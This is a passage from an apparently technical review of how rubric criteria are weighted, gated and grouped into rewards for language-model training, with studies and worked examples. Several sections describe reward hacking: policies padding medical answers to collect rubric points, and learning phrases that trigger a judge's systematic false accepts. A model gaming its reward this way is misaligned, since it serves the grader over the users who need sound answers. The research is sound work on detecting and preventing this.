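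Fan and colleagues also trained a policy to write with each kind of reward, using three random seeds. The untrained model scored 43.3 on the benchmark WritingBench. Training raised the score to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with the judge's probabilities, and 52.2 with clipped scores. These gaps are many times larger than the variation between seeds. The researchers did not test yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric-graded rewards use, so the experiment shows the benefit of clipping only for developers who already train on continuous scores.

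The same paper compares equal weights with the official importance weights in PointRubric. The official weights improved the ranking in four of ten combinations of judge and scoring method, worsened it in four and made no difference in two. But Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met. This standard treats all criteria as equally important, which puts importance weights at a disadvantage.

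### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality $z$, much as a test estimates ability from answers. The probability that a response meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which half of the responses would meet the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the probability of meeting it rises with quality. The Rasch model for judges, described earlier, gives each criterion its own difficulty but assumes the same discrimination for all of them.

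A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and is updated on new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all the response's verdicts, shrunk slightly towards zero.

Two responses that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards. Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, discriminations of 1 and a standard normal pull.

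| Criteria met | Reward with equal weights | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 0.33 | −0.34 |

Surprising verdicts affect the reward most, such as when a good response misses an easy criterion, which lowers its reward, or a poor response meets a hard one, which raises it. No fixed set of weights would reproduce this at every level of quality. However, the effect depends on using a normal curve. With a logistic curve, which exam boards also use, each pair in the table would tie, because responses are ranked only by the summed discriminations of the criteria they meet. Yazdani and colleagues found that the normal curve separated 83% of such ties on medical prompts and 39% on science prompts. Someone writing a rubric would have no obvious reason to prefer one curve to the other.

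With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method beat the weighted sum by an average of 1.7 points over four datasets (75.5 versus 73.8). The evaluation used the rubrics' original weights, so the policy scored higher under those weights than the one trained on them directly. But each figure comes from one training run. With two other models as the policy, the share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower than with the weighted sum in one case and 0.1 points higher in the other. The method led to shorter responses with all three models.

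A criterion's difficulty seems to matter more than its discrimination. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict and predicted it from the others. The full model scored 79.5 on a measure where 50 is chance, and a version that gave every criterion the same discrimination scored 79.4.

The model can limit the effect of criteria that the judge assesses badly. In simulations where errors affected only some criteria, the model's advantages stayed closer to the error-free advantages than those from a simple count did. The count did slightly better when errors affected all criteria alike or when the judge was lenient towards long responses.

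The same two numbers can also reduce how many criteria need judging. After judging each criterion, the system chooses the next one by how much information it should add about the responses in the group. When the system judged half the criteria, the trained policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO on all of them, and each training step took about a quarter less time.

All of this assumes that every criterion in a rubric reflects one shared quality. The assumption is a fair approximation for these datasets, where the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. It fits the fever example poorly because A and C cover urgent care, while B and D cover comfort advice. If informative, well-organised responses often omitted the urgent-care advice, the model would count that criterion as weak evidence of quality and give it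 little influence.

### Reweighting by variation among responses

Other methods keep the weighted sum but shift weight towards criteria on which the current responses differ. POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, starts from human weights and criteria that the rubric's author has sorted into dimensions such as accuracy and completeness. After each pass through the training data, it works as follows:

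1. For each criterion, take the standard deviation of the verdicts in the group.
2. Divide it by the weighted average for the criteria in the same dimension.
3. Average the result with 1, and keep it between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. Move the criterion's current factor a fifth of the way towards this number.
5. Multiply the human weight by the factor, then rescale so that each dimension keeps the same total weight.

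In the fever example, with all five criteria in one dimension, the factors would approach 1.03 for criteria that two responses meet and 0.96 for those that three meet. The comfort-advice criterion would get the same increase as the urgent-care criterion, because half the responses meet each one.

A criterion with unanimous verdicts moves toward the minimum of 0.67. In a single weighted sum, reducing its weight would have no effect after GRPO's rescaling. POW3R moves the freed weight to the other criteria in the same dimension, so a dimension with many unanimous criteria regains influence relative to the other dimensions.

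Tyagi and colleagues trained six combinations of policy and dataset, with three runs for each reward. POW3R beat the ordinary weighted sum in all six, by an average of 2.2 points. The evaluation again used fixed weights, so the gain doesn't come from changing the target. But giving every dimension the same total weight accounted for 1.0 of those points, before any reweighting by variation.

*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method, DIVA, which weights each criterion by the variance of its scores across the responses. They report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion more weight if the responses differ on it and less if its results duplicate those of other criteria. Combining these weights with the original importance weights gave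 an average score of 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for importance weights alone.

Other groups' tests of POW3R found smaller benefits than its developers did:

| Tested by | Policy | Fixed weights | POW3R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues | Average of six combinations of policy and dataset (images or HealthBench) | 36.2 | 38.4 | +2.2 |
| Yazdani and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, medicine, science and mixed tasks | 73.8 | 74.7 | +0.9 |
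| *RuACT* (own version) | Qwen3-4B, medicine and science | 56.5 | 57.3 | +0.8 |
| *RuACT* (own version) | Qwen3-1.7B, medicine and science | 45.0 | 45.3 | +0.2 |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, chat and writing | 54.8 | 53.0 | −1.8 |

Scores aren't comparable across rows, but the differences within each row roughly show the size of the effect. Shen and colleagues used only three to five criteria per prompt, which may have left POW3R too few to reweight usefully. Yazdani and colleagues also tested DIVA, which scored 0.7 points below the weighted sum. Reweighting by variation probably helps a little with long rubrics, but the evidence doesn't suggest a large benefit.

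### Evidence that the formula matters little

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the formula that combined them into a score. They checked how often each formula gave the better of two responses the higher score. With one judge, a flat weighted sum did so 73.2% of the time and the three alternatives 72.2% to 72.6%. With another judge, the figures were 73.0% for the flat sum, 73.3% for a different weighting scheme, and 71.3% for two formulas that combined scores up a hierarchy of criteria. They conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than the formula.

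Their result doesn't show that importance weights are unnecessary, because the flat sum already used importance weights from 1 to 5, and they didn't test equal weights. They also tested only judging, not training. Getting one more pair in a hundred right is a trivial improvement in judging, but it could matter more in training, where the same kind of pair may come up thousands of times.

Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation, which produces a single overall rating, did better than a sum with fixed weights. They describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle" and hard to tune, though easier to interpret.

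However, the two procedures differ in more than their weights. The implicit judge receives all the criteria together, can reward qualities that no criterion mentions, and rates the response on a ten-point scale instead of making separate yes-or-no decisions. It can also give a low rating to any response that fails an Essential criterion, which a weighted sum can't do. A fairer test would keep the separate verdicts and compare the hand-set weights with equal or learned ones.

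### Importance and information

These methods differ partly because a weight can serve two purposes. It can reflect how much a criterion matters in a good response, or it can be chosen to make the total score as informative as possible about which response is better. A rubric's author can decide how important a criterion is before seeing any responses, but how informative the criterion is depends on the policy, the judge and the other criteria, and changes during training.

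The two purposes conflict most over essential requirements that a policy nearly always meets. Suppose 15 of 16 responses recommend urgent care for a baby, and 8 give comfort advice. The variance of the verdicts is 0.059 for urgent care and 0.25 for comfort advice. A method that multiplied the assigned weights, 1.0 and 0.3, by these variances would give urgent care a weight of 0.059 and comfort advice 0.075. The one response that failed to send the baby to a doctor would lose less reward for that than a response would lose for leaving out the comfort advice.

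POW3R's limits prevent that reversal. Its factors can change the ratio of two weights by at most 1.5/0.67, or about 2.2, and the assigned weights here differ by a factor of 3.3. But an Important criterion could still outweigh an Essential one, since its weight could rise from 0.7 to 1.05 while the Essential criterion's weight falls from 1.0 to 0.67.

If the criteria discriminate equally well, Rubric Response Theory instead penalises a good response more for missing the easy urgent-care criterion than for missing the comfort advice. Both methods are designed to extract information, so a developer told to "use the most informative weights" would still have to decide whether to give more weight to criteria that separate many responses or to verdicts that are surprising for a particular response.

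*InfraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, gives more weight to checks that fewer attempts pass. If a share $p$ of all attempts pass a check, its weight is $(1-p)+0.1$. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but fails the hardest one can score about 0.53, compared with 0.875 under equal weights. A check that no agent passes gets the highest weight, though it can't distinguish between the agents tested. POW3R would move that check's weight towards the minimum. The InfraBench rule makes sense for reporting how much agents still can't do, but in training, the weight on such a check would have no effect until some response passed it.

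*InfraBench* also freezes its weights after calculating them, so that later scores remain comparable. A policy trained with changing weights needs to be scored with a fixed set as well. Otherwise, a change in the weights could raise its average reward even if its responses hadn't improved.

Fixed importance weights are also useful when every response gets the same verdict on a criterion. As long as every response urges urgent care, the weight of 1.0 has no effect. Once the policy starts omitting that advice, the verdicts differ again and the full weight applies immediately. A weight that had been lowered because the criterion was uninformative would take time to recover. In POW3R, the factor would move only a fifth of the way back after each pass through the data.

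## How should mandatory and optional criteria be combined?

In the fever example, response B omits the advice to seek care, but its explanation, list of danger signs and tips on comfort earn enough points to bring its weighted sum to 0.72. The group mean is 0.61, so GRPO reinforces B and discourages A, which advises taking the baby to a doctor but scores only 0.53.

If the formula instead gave zero to any response that fails C1, the criterion on urgent care, B and D would get zero, A and C would keep their rewards, and the mean would fall to 0.36. This gate would raise A's advantage from −0.35 to 0.43 and lower B's from 0.47 to −0.93. But B and D would then tie, although D tells the parent to wait and B doesn't.

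### Compensatory, conjunctive and mixed rules

Exam boards face the same choice when a test has several parts. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give the example of a student who scores 20 in geometry, where the pass mark is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. A conjunctive rule requires a pass in each part, so the student fails. A compensatory rule uses only the total, so the student passes, because 56 points is exactly the combined pass mark.

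Zieky and Perie think compensation makes sense in many school subjects, because people's strengths often offset their weaknesses. It makes no sense in a test for learners of English, where excellent reading doesn't make up for being unable to speak.

Licensing exams exist to ensure minimum competence and protect the public (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, 2025). Because so much depends on the result, some use a mixed rule. According to *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017), candidates must reach a compensatory total and also show competence on one or a few critical items. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, cites an earlier finding by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn that conjunctive rules are more appropriate when wrongly accepting someone has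 serious consequences. Park, Kim and Lee (2022) also list a complementary rule, under which passing any one part is enough.

Conjunctive rules reduce reliability because a score on a few questions is less reliable than a total over many. Zieky and Perie warn that the least reliable part can decide who passes. In Douglas's simulations in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, the compensatory rule performed well under almost all conditions.

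Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated the effect for 147 medical students in Heidelberg, who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. They used the method from Douglas and Mislevy's *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* (2010). The method infers the distribution of students' true scores from the exams' reliabilities, then calculates how often measurement error puts a student on the wrong side of a pass mark.

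| | One exam alone | All three exams | All three, with two retakes of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent students who fail | At most 2% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Students below the standard who pass | About a third | 17% | 53% |

Requiring students to pass all three exams roughly halves the share of weak students who get through, but it fails more competent ones. Allowing retakes, which amounts to a complementary rule within each exam, lets more weak students through and fails fewer competent ones. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, yet only 36% of the students who failed the three-exam rule were truly below the standard. Weak students made up 2.3% of the class, so a small error rate among the competent majority produced more failures than the weak students did.

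The same thing can happen to a gate late in training. Suppose only 2% of responses omit the urgent-care advice, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of responses that include it and wrongly accepts 10% of those that don't. The gate then gives 6.7% of responses a zero, and nearly three quarters of those zeros are mistakes.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a training run that had the fault from the fever example on a large scale. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with an ordinary weighted sum and graded it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's general physician-written criteria, which the training rubrics didn't include. One such criterion is whether a response states an emergency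 referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion was that the referral not be buried in text.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, changes the rubric before training:

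1. A language model sorts a prompt's criteria, typically 20 to 30, into two to five groups. For triage, these cover ruling out dangerous causes, deciding on tests, and telling the patient where to go.
2. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
3. Each group gets the summed weight of its criteria.
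4. During training, the judge returns one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

The rule is conjunctive within a group and compensatory between groups. If the policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, and group $k$ has weight $W_k$, then the gain in expected reward from improving on criterion $i$ of that group is

$$\frac{\partial\operatorname{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

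where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Take a group of three criteria that carries half the total weight. Making one of them 10 percentage points more likely adds 0.041 to the expected reward if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.005 if it meets them 30% of the time. A weighted sum would add 0.017 in both cases. Isolated fragments therefore earn little under grouping, and completing a nearly finished group earns a lot.

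The researchers compared many variants, with three training runs each:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria at triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
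| All criteria in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One holistic rating based on the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered almost 9 of the 28 lost points, so the formula for combining them matters. Partial credit and a holistic rating did as well as strict conjunction, so requiring every criterion to be met isn't essential. None of the successful variants without an added criterion had the judge score a criterion on its own.

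The problem also came partly from the rubric. Adding one criterion, which requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, improved results with the plain weighted sum nearly as much as regrouping did. Some of the gain was to be expected, because this criterion is almost the same as the physician criteria used in the test. Still, a developer who sees answers grow long and unfocused can try adding the missing requirement before changing the formula.

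Every trained version in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. A high score on one group of criteria can still offset a low score on another. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Adding a strong penalty for departing from the untrained model raised ProRubric's appropriateness to 53.6, but coverage fell to 28.4, little better than before training. Supervised training on good example answers, with no rubric reward, reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric.

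The size of the fall also depends on the judge. The loss under the weighted sum was 28 points when measured with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evaluation judge, but 8 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. ProRubric beat the weighted sum under both judges, by 10.8 and 6.1 points respectively.

Before training, the researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers to see how different changes affected each reward. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. ProRubric cut the gain from naming an item to 2.2 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2. One likely reason is that many answers already failed the relevant group, so they could not lose more points there.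 ProRubric's improvement therefore seems to come more from not rewarding padding than from penalizing the omission of vital advice.

### A gate on essential criteria

Yu and colleagues apply a gate to the entire reward in RLR3, their system for questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, unless one of these conditions reduces it to zero:

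- At least one essential criterion scores below 0.5.
- At least two essential criteria score from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.
- The response has a serious format fault, such as repeating itself endlessly or mixing languages.

A response is therefore allowed one partly met essential criterion, but not two. In the fever example, this rule gives the same rewards as the simple gate on C1.

Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the rollout group, because some programs that compare texts give over 0.9 both to a response with one mistake and to a response with ten. That leaves little difference for GRPO to use. If every response in the group scores above a set threshold, they stretch the scores so that the lowest is 0.5 and the highest is 1.

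Combined with the gate, this step can give a nearly perfect response a reward of zero. Suppose the responses in a group score between 0.90 and 1.00 on two essential criteria. A response with 0.95 on both gets 0.75 on both after stretching. That counts as two partly met criteria, so its reward is zero. Criteria scored only as 0, 0.5 or 1 avoid this problem if the threshold is 0.5, because stretching then leaves the scores unchanged.

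Models trained with RLR3 scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The comparison changed the whole reward, including the rubrics and the program checks, so it doesn't isolate the gate's contribution.

### Discounting a criterion when its prerequisite fails

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder rule. In its method, GEAR, failing one criterion reduces the credit for others that depend on it. For example, a response earns less for its use of evidence if it gets the facts wrong.

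1. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the rubric and marks which criteria depend on which. A dependency can be a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation, meaning that one criterion determines whether another applies at all.
2. The judge estimates the probability $p_i$ that the response meets each criterion.
3. The formula discounts each probability according to the state of its prerequisites.
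4. The reward is the weighted sum of the discounted probabilities, divided by the total positive weight.

The discounted probability is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of criterion $i$. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite definitely fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation.

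Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a plain sum and with hard gating, which removes all credit for a criterion if its prerequisite fails. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the average score on medical, writing and legal benchmarks was 66.4 for the plain sum, 64.0 for hard gating and 72.6 for GEAR. The ranking was the same with a Llama model. Connecting criteria at random lowered GEAR's medical score to slightly below the plain sum's, so the benefit depends on identifying real dependencies.

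A developer can get part of this benefit by writing the conditions into the text of the dependent criteria and keeping the plain sum. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

The table applies each rule to the four fever responses, with advantages in brackets. For grouping, C1 and C5 form one group (what to do), C2 and C3 form another (the reasons and signs), and C4 is in a group of its own. For discounting, C1 is a strong prerequisite for C2, C3 and C4.

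| Response | Weighted sum | Gate on C1 | Groups | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent care, little else | 0.53 (−0.35) | 0.53 (0.43) | 0.53 (0.09) | 0.53 (0.21) |
| B: informative, no urgent care | 0.72 (0.47) | 0.00 (−0.93) | 0.47 (−0.09) | 0.34 (−0.37) |
| C: all but comfort advice | 0.92 (1.29) | 0.92 (1.44) | 0.92 (1.41) | 0.92 (1.46) |
| D: recommends waiting | 0.28 (−1.41) | 0.00 (−0.93) | 0.08 (−1.41) | 0.06 (−1.30) |

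All three alternatives put A above B, but grouping does so only narrowly. Grouping and discounting also keep B above D. Discounting puts A above B only if the discount is strong enough. With the factor for a weak prerequisite, B would score 0.533 and A 0.528.

A larger weight for C1 could also fix this example. If C1 had a weight of 2.7, more than the other four criteria combined, every response that recommends urgent care would outrank every response that doesn't. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made a much smaller change when it tripled the weights of critical criteria. If all the criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones together ended up with a little under 40% of the positive weight, so the others could still outweigh them. That experiment failed, but it doesn't show that a dominant weight would fail.

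### Why hard gating failed in one study

Hard gating did worse than a plain sum in Lv and colleagues' study, while strict grouping did better than a plain sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This is partly because the studies measured different things. Lv and colleagues scored all their policies on the benchmarks' own rubrics, which mostly reward meeting more criteria, so a policy that gave the vital advice but dropped some extras would lose points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping helped most on separate criteria about appropriateness, which Lv and colleagues didn't use.

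That can't be the whole explanation, because grouping also raised coverage, which is the same kind of additive score. The procedures also differed. ProRubric's judge returns one verdict on a group of requirements, so it can weigh a small lapse against the rest. Under hard gating, the judge assesses criteria separately and a formula then removes credit, so one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite can wipe out the credit for several correct ones. The judge in the hard-gating study was also a small model, Qwen3-8B, and so was the model that marked the dependencies. People who checked 180 of these dependencies found that about 8% weren't real.

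According to human labels from the same study, when the prerequisite was actually met, hard gating preserved only 23% of the credit that the dependent criteria deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. A larger automatic check based on the judge's own scores found a much smaller difference (19% for hard gating and 27% for GEAR), so the size of GEAR's advantage is uncertain.

The discount helps because it changes gradually. If noise lowered the judge's probability for a strong prerequisite from 0.55 to 0.45, hard gating with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove all the credit for the dependent criterion, while GEAR would reduce the share of credit kept from 64% to 56%.

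### How judging errors add up behind a gate

Errors accumulate quickly when several criteria are mandatory. If a judge wrongly rejects a share $f$ of met criteria, and the errors are independent, a response that meets all $n$ mandatory criteria passes with probability $(1-f)^n$:

| Mandatory criteria | 1% wrongly rejected | 5% wrongly rejected | 10% wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
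| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |

If a judge has a 5% chance of error on each of five mandatory criteria, and the errors are independent, nearly one in four fully adequate responses gets zero. Real errors may cluster in the same responses, which would lower that share. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of criteria and got every criterion right in 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. With independent errors, the second figure would have been about 85%.

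A single mandatory criterion also makes the reward less reliable, because an error on it changes the whole reward. Suppose the judge makes mistakes only on C1 in the fever example, with 5% false rejects and 10% false accepts. The reliability of the four rewards is then 0.91 with the weighted sum and 0.72 with the gate. But the gate is more valid here, because it ranks A above B 85.5% of the time, while the weighted sum never does, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

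Repeating the judge's call on mandatory criteria can recover some of that reliability, but the result depends on how the developer combines the calls. Accepting a criterion if any of three calls returns "met" follows the same rule as the retakes in Heidelberg. If the errors are independent, this rule almost eliminates false rejects but raises false accepts from 10% to 27%, while a majority vote reduces false rejects to 0.7% and false accepts to 2.8%. Neither approach removes errors that the judge repeats on every call, and a policy may learn to exploit those. A gate should therefore use criteria that a program can check where possible.

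### When the whole group scores zero

A gate can also leave GRPO with no reward differences to learn from. If each response passes the gate with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a group of 16, this happens 19% of the time if the pass rate is 10%, 44% if it is 5%, and 72% if it is 2%. The policy is therefore most likely to get no signal on the prompts where it most needs to learn.

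The version of ProRubric that put all the criteria in a single group gave every rollout the same reward in 63% to 66% of rollout groups. It matched ordinary ProRubric on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage. When the criteria are split into several smaller groups, the policy gets credit for completing one part of the answer before it can complete every part.

Another option is to multiply a failing response's weighted sum by a small number, such as 0.2, instead of zero. In the fever example, this would give B 0.14 and D 0.06, restoring the difference between them. But if every response in the group fails, GRPO cancels the shared factor, and the advantages are exactly those of the ungated weighted sum. The policy would then learn at full strength which response had the best comfort tips, even though none advised urgent care. With a zero gate, it would learn nothing from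 that group. Learning from secondary criteria may help early in training by keeping other skills improving, but it can also encourage the padding that the gate is supposed to prevent.

To make sure that some responses pass the gate, a developer can first run the untrained policy on each prompt, measure how often it meets the mandatory criteria, and hold back the prompts where it almost never does. Training on good examples before using the gate would also help.

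### Penalties

A rule that subtracts points for a fault is still compensatory. A fifth response to the parent might meet C1 to C4 but add that waiting until morning is also fine. It would fail only C5 and earn 0.75, more than A or B, although the added sentence could undo the urgent advice. A larger penalty would lower that reward, but in a long rubric the policy could still offset it with points from other criteria.

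ProRubric treats a fault as a condition that must not occur. If the fault is present, its whole group fails, even if the response meets the group's other criteria. With the grouping in the table above, the fifth response would lose credit for both C1 and C5, and its score would fall to 0.47.

Failure clauses extend this to faults that no criterion mentions. In the experiment with edited answers, adding an unnecessary high-risk medical test raised the weighted sum by a negligible 0.3 points but lowered the ProRubric score by 5.8. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness after training by 2.3 points, but scores vary by about that much between training runs, so it isn't clear how much the clauses contribute.

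Some penalties should apply only in certain circumstances. For example, Lv and colleagues note that penalizing a response for omitting a caveat about medical uncertainty makes sense only if the response gives clinical advice. GEAR handles this with an activation dependency. The same idea would fix a flaw in the fever rubric, where an empty response earns 0.25 for not telling the parent to wait. The rubric could give that credit only to responses that tell the parent what to do.

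A wrong dependency can make a penalty too weak. GEAR discounts penalties as it does credit, and it lets important positive criteria be prerequisites for penalties. Suppose a rubric penalises advice to give the baby aspirin, and the annotating model marks urgent-care advice as a strong prerequisite for that penalty. A response that recommends aspirin and omits the urgent-care advice would then get only a fifth of the penalty, even though harmful content should count in full whether or not the rest of the response is good.

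### When each rule is justified

A compensatory rule suits criteria that can reasonably substitute for one another, such as the points a research report might cover or the strengths of a piece of writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, in tests on other subjects, training on the weighted sum raised a general measure of appropriateness by 16 points in writing but lowered it in medicine, science and dialogue. The weighted sum also scored slightly higher than ProRubric on a benchmark of research questions, where breadth is part of the goal. Compensation is also safer when the judge is unreliable, because one wrong verdict changes the score by only that criterion's weight.

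Grouping is appropriate when requirements have little value separately. For example, a drug's name is of little use without the dose, and so is a recommendation that another sentence contradicts. A discount is appropriate when only one requirement depends on the other. For example, the advice to seek care is valuable on its own, but an explanation of why the baby's age matters is worth less without that advice.

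Gating the whole reward on a criterion needs a stronger justification, because a response that fails the criterion must be unacceptable however good the rest is. The advice to seek urgent care for a six-week-old with a fever meets this test, but the comfort advice and most of what a rubric writer might label Essential do not. The policy must also meet the criterion often enough for groups to contain both passes and failures, and the judge must rarely reject it by mistake. If at least 95% of fully adequate responses are to pass, a rubric can have at most five mandatory criteria when the judge's false-reject rate is 1% per criterion, and only one when the rate is 5%.

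## What happens to judging errors during training?

A reliability figure from before training becomes less informative as the policy adapts to its judge, to a degree that depends on the kind of error the judge makes. The policy can't learn to produce random errors, which mostly slow its learning. But if the judge consistently gives undeserved credit to one kind of response, the policy can learn to write such responses, so an error that was rare at the start can become common.

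In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Error rates can also change because the model writing the answers improves. One judge in their review, working without an answer key, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

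### Two errors with the same rate

Suppose a judge credits every response that recommends urgent care for the feverish baby, and 10% of the responses that don't. Those 10% might be random, or they might be the responses that end with "contact a doctor if you are worried", which the judge mistakes for urgent-care advice.

On the untrained policy's responses, the two versions of the judge have the same false-accept rate and the same kappa. The second version would even look more reliable in a study of repeated calls, because it makes the same mistake every time. But during training, the policy can learn to add the closing line that triggers this mistake. If 80% of the failing responses come to end with that line, the second version's false-accept rate will be 80%.

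Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO when every response is simply good or bad. The result depends on Youden's index, $J$, the share of good responses that get credit minus the share of bad ones that do. (For a yes-or-no criterion, this is the reward gain described earlier.) If the policy writes a bad response with probability $p$, then

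$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad responses die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, bad responses take over. In this model, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

The slowdown gets worse as the policy improves. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good responses and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, $J$ is 0.8. When half the responses are bad, the policy learns at 80% of the error-free speed. When only 2% are bad, it learns at about 35%, because most of the judge's rejections are mistakes. Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so a policy that learns more slowly usually ends up worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, a coding model that Rad and colleagues trained with $J$ at 0.3 scored 16.0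 if most errors were false rejects and 14.6 if most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### How much random error a policy tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems. Each problem has three unit tests that work much like criteria in a rubric. The researchers reversed test results at random in four ways, each with a probability of 10%, and then scored the trained policy with the correct tests.

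| What they reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| Every result in a rollout group | 0.883 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 |
| Every result for one response | 0.863 |
| Single results | 0.852 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so the policy learned a lot in every case. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. With a 10% chance of reversal, the average advantage is $0.8A$, which has the same sign as $A$, so the reversals do little harm. Even with a 20% chance, the score stayed within about a point of the error-free score.

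Errors on single results are a better model of a rubric judge's random mistakes, and they caused the largest drop, about three points, though only two runs support that figure. Such errors can change the order of responses within a group, as the disputed danger signs did in the fever example.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted which tests would pass. The best score during training was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judges' errors weren't random, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

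Other models can tolerate fewer judging errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were wrong, although $J$ was still 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on the same task. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise correct reward. The table gives the share of new sums the trained models solved.

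| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Untrained model* | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
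| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

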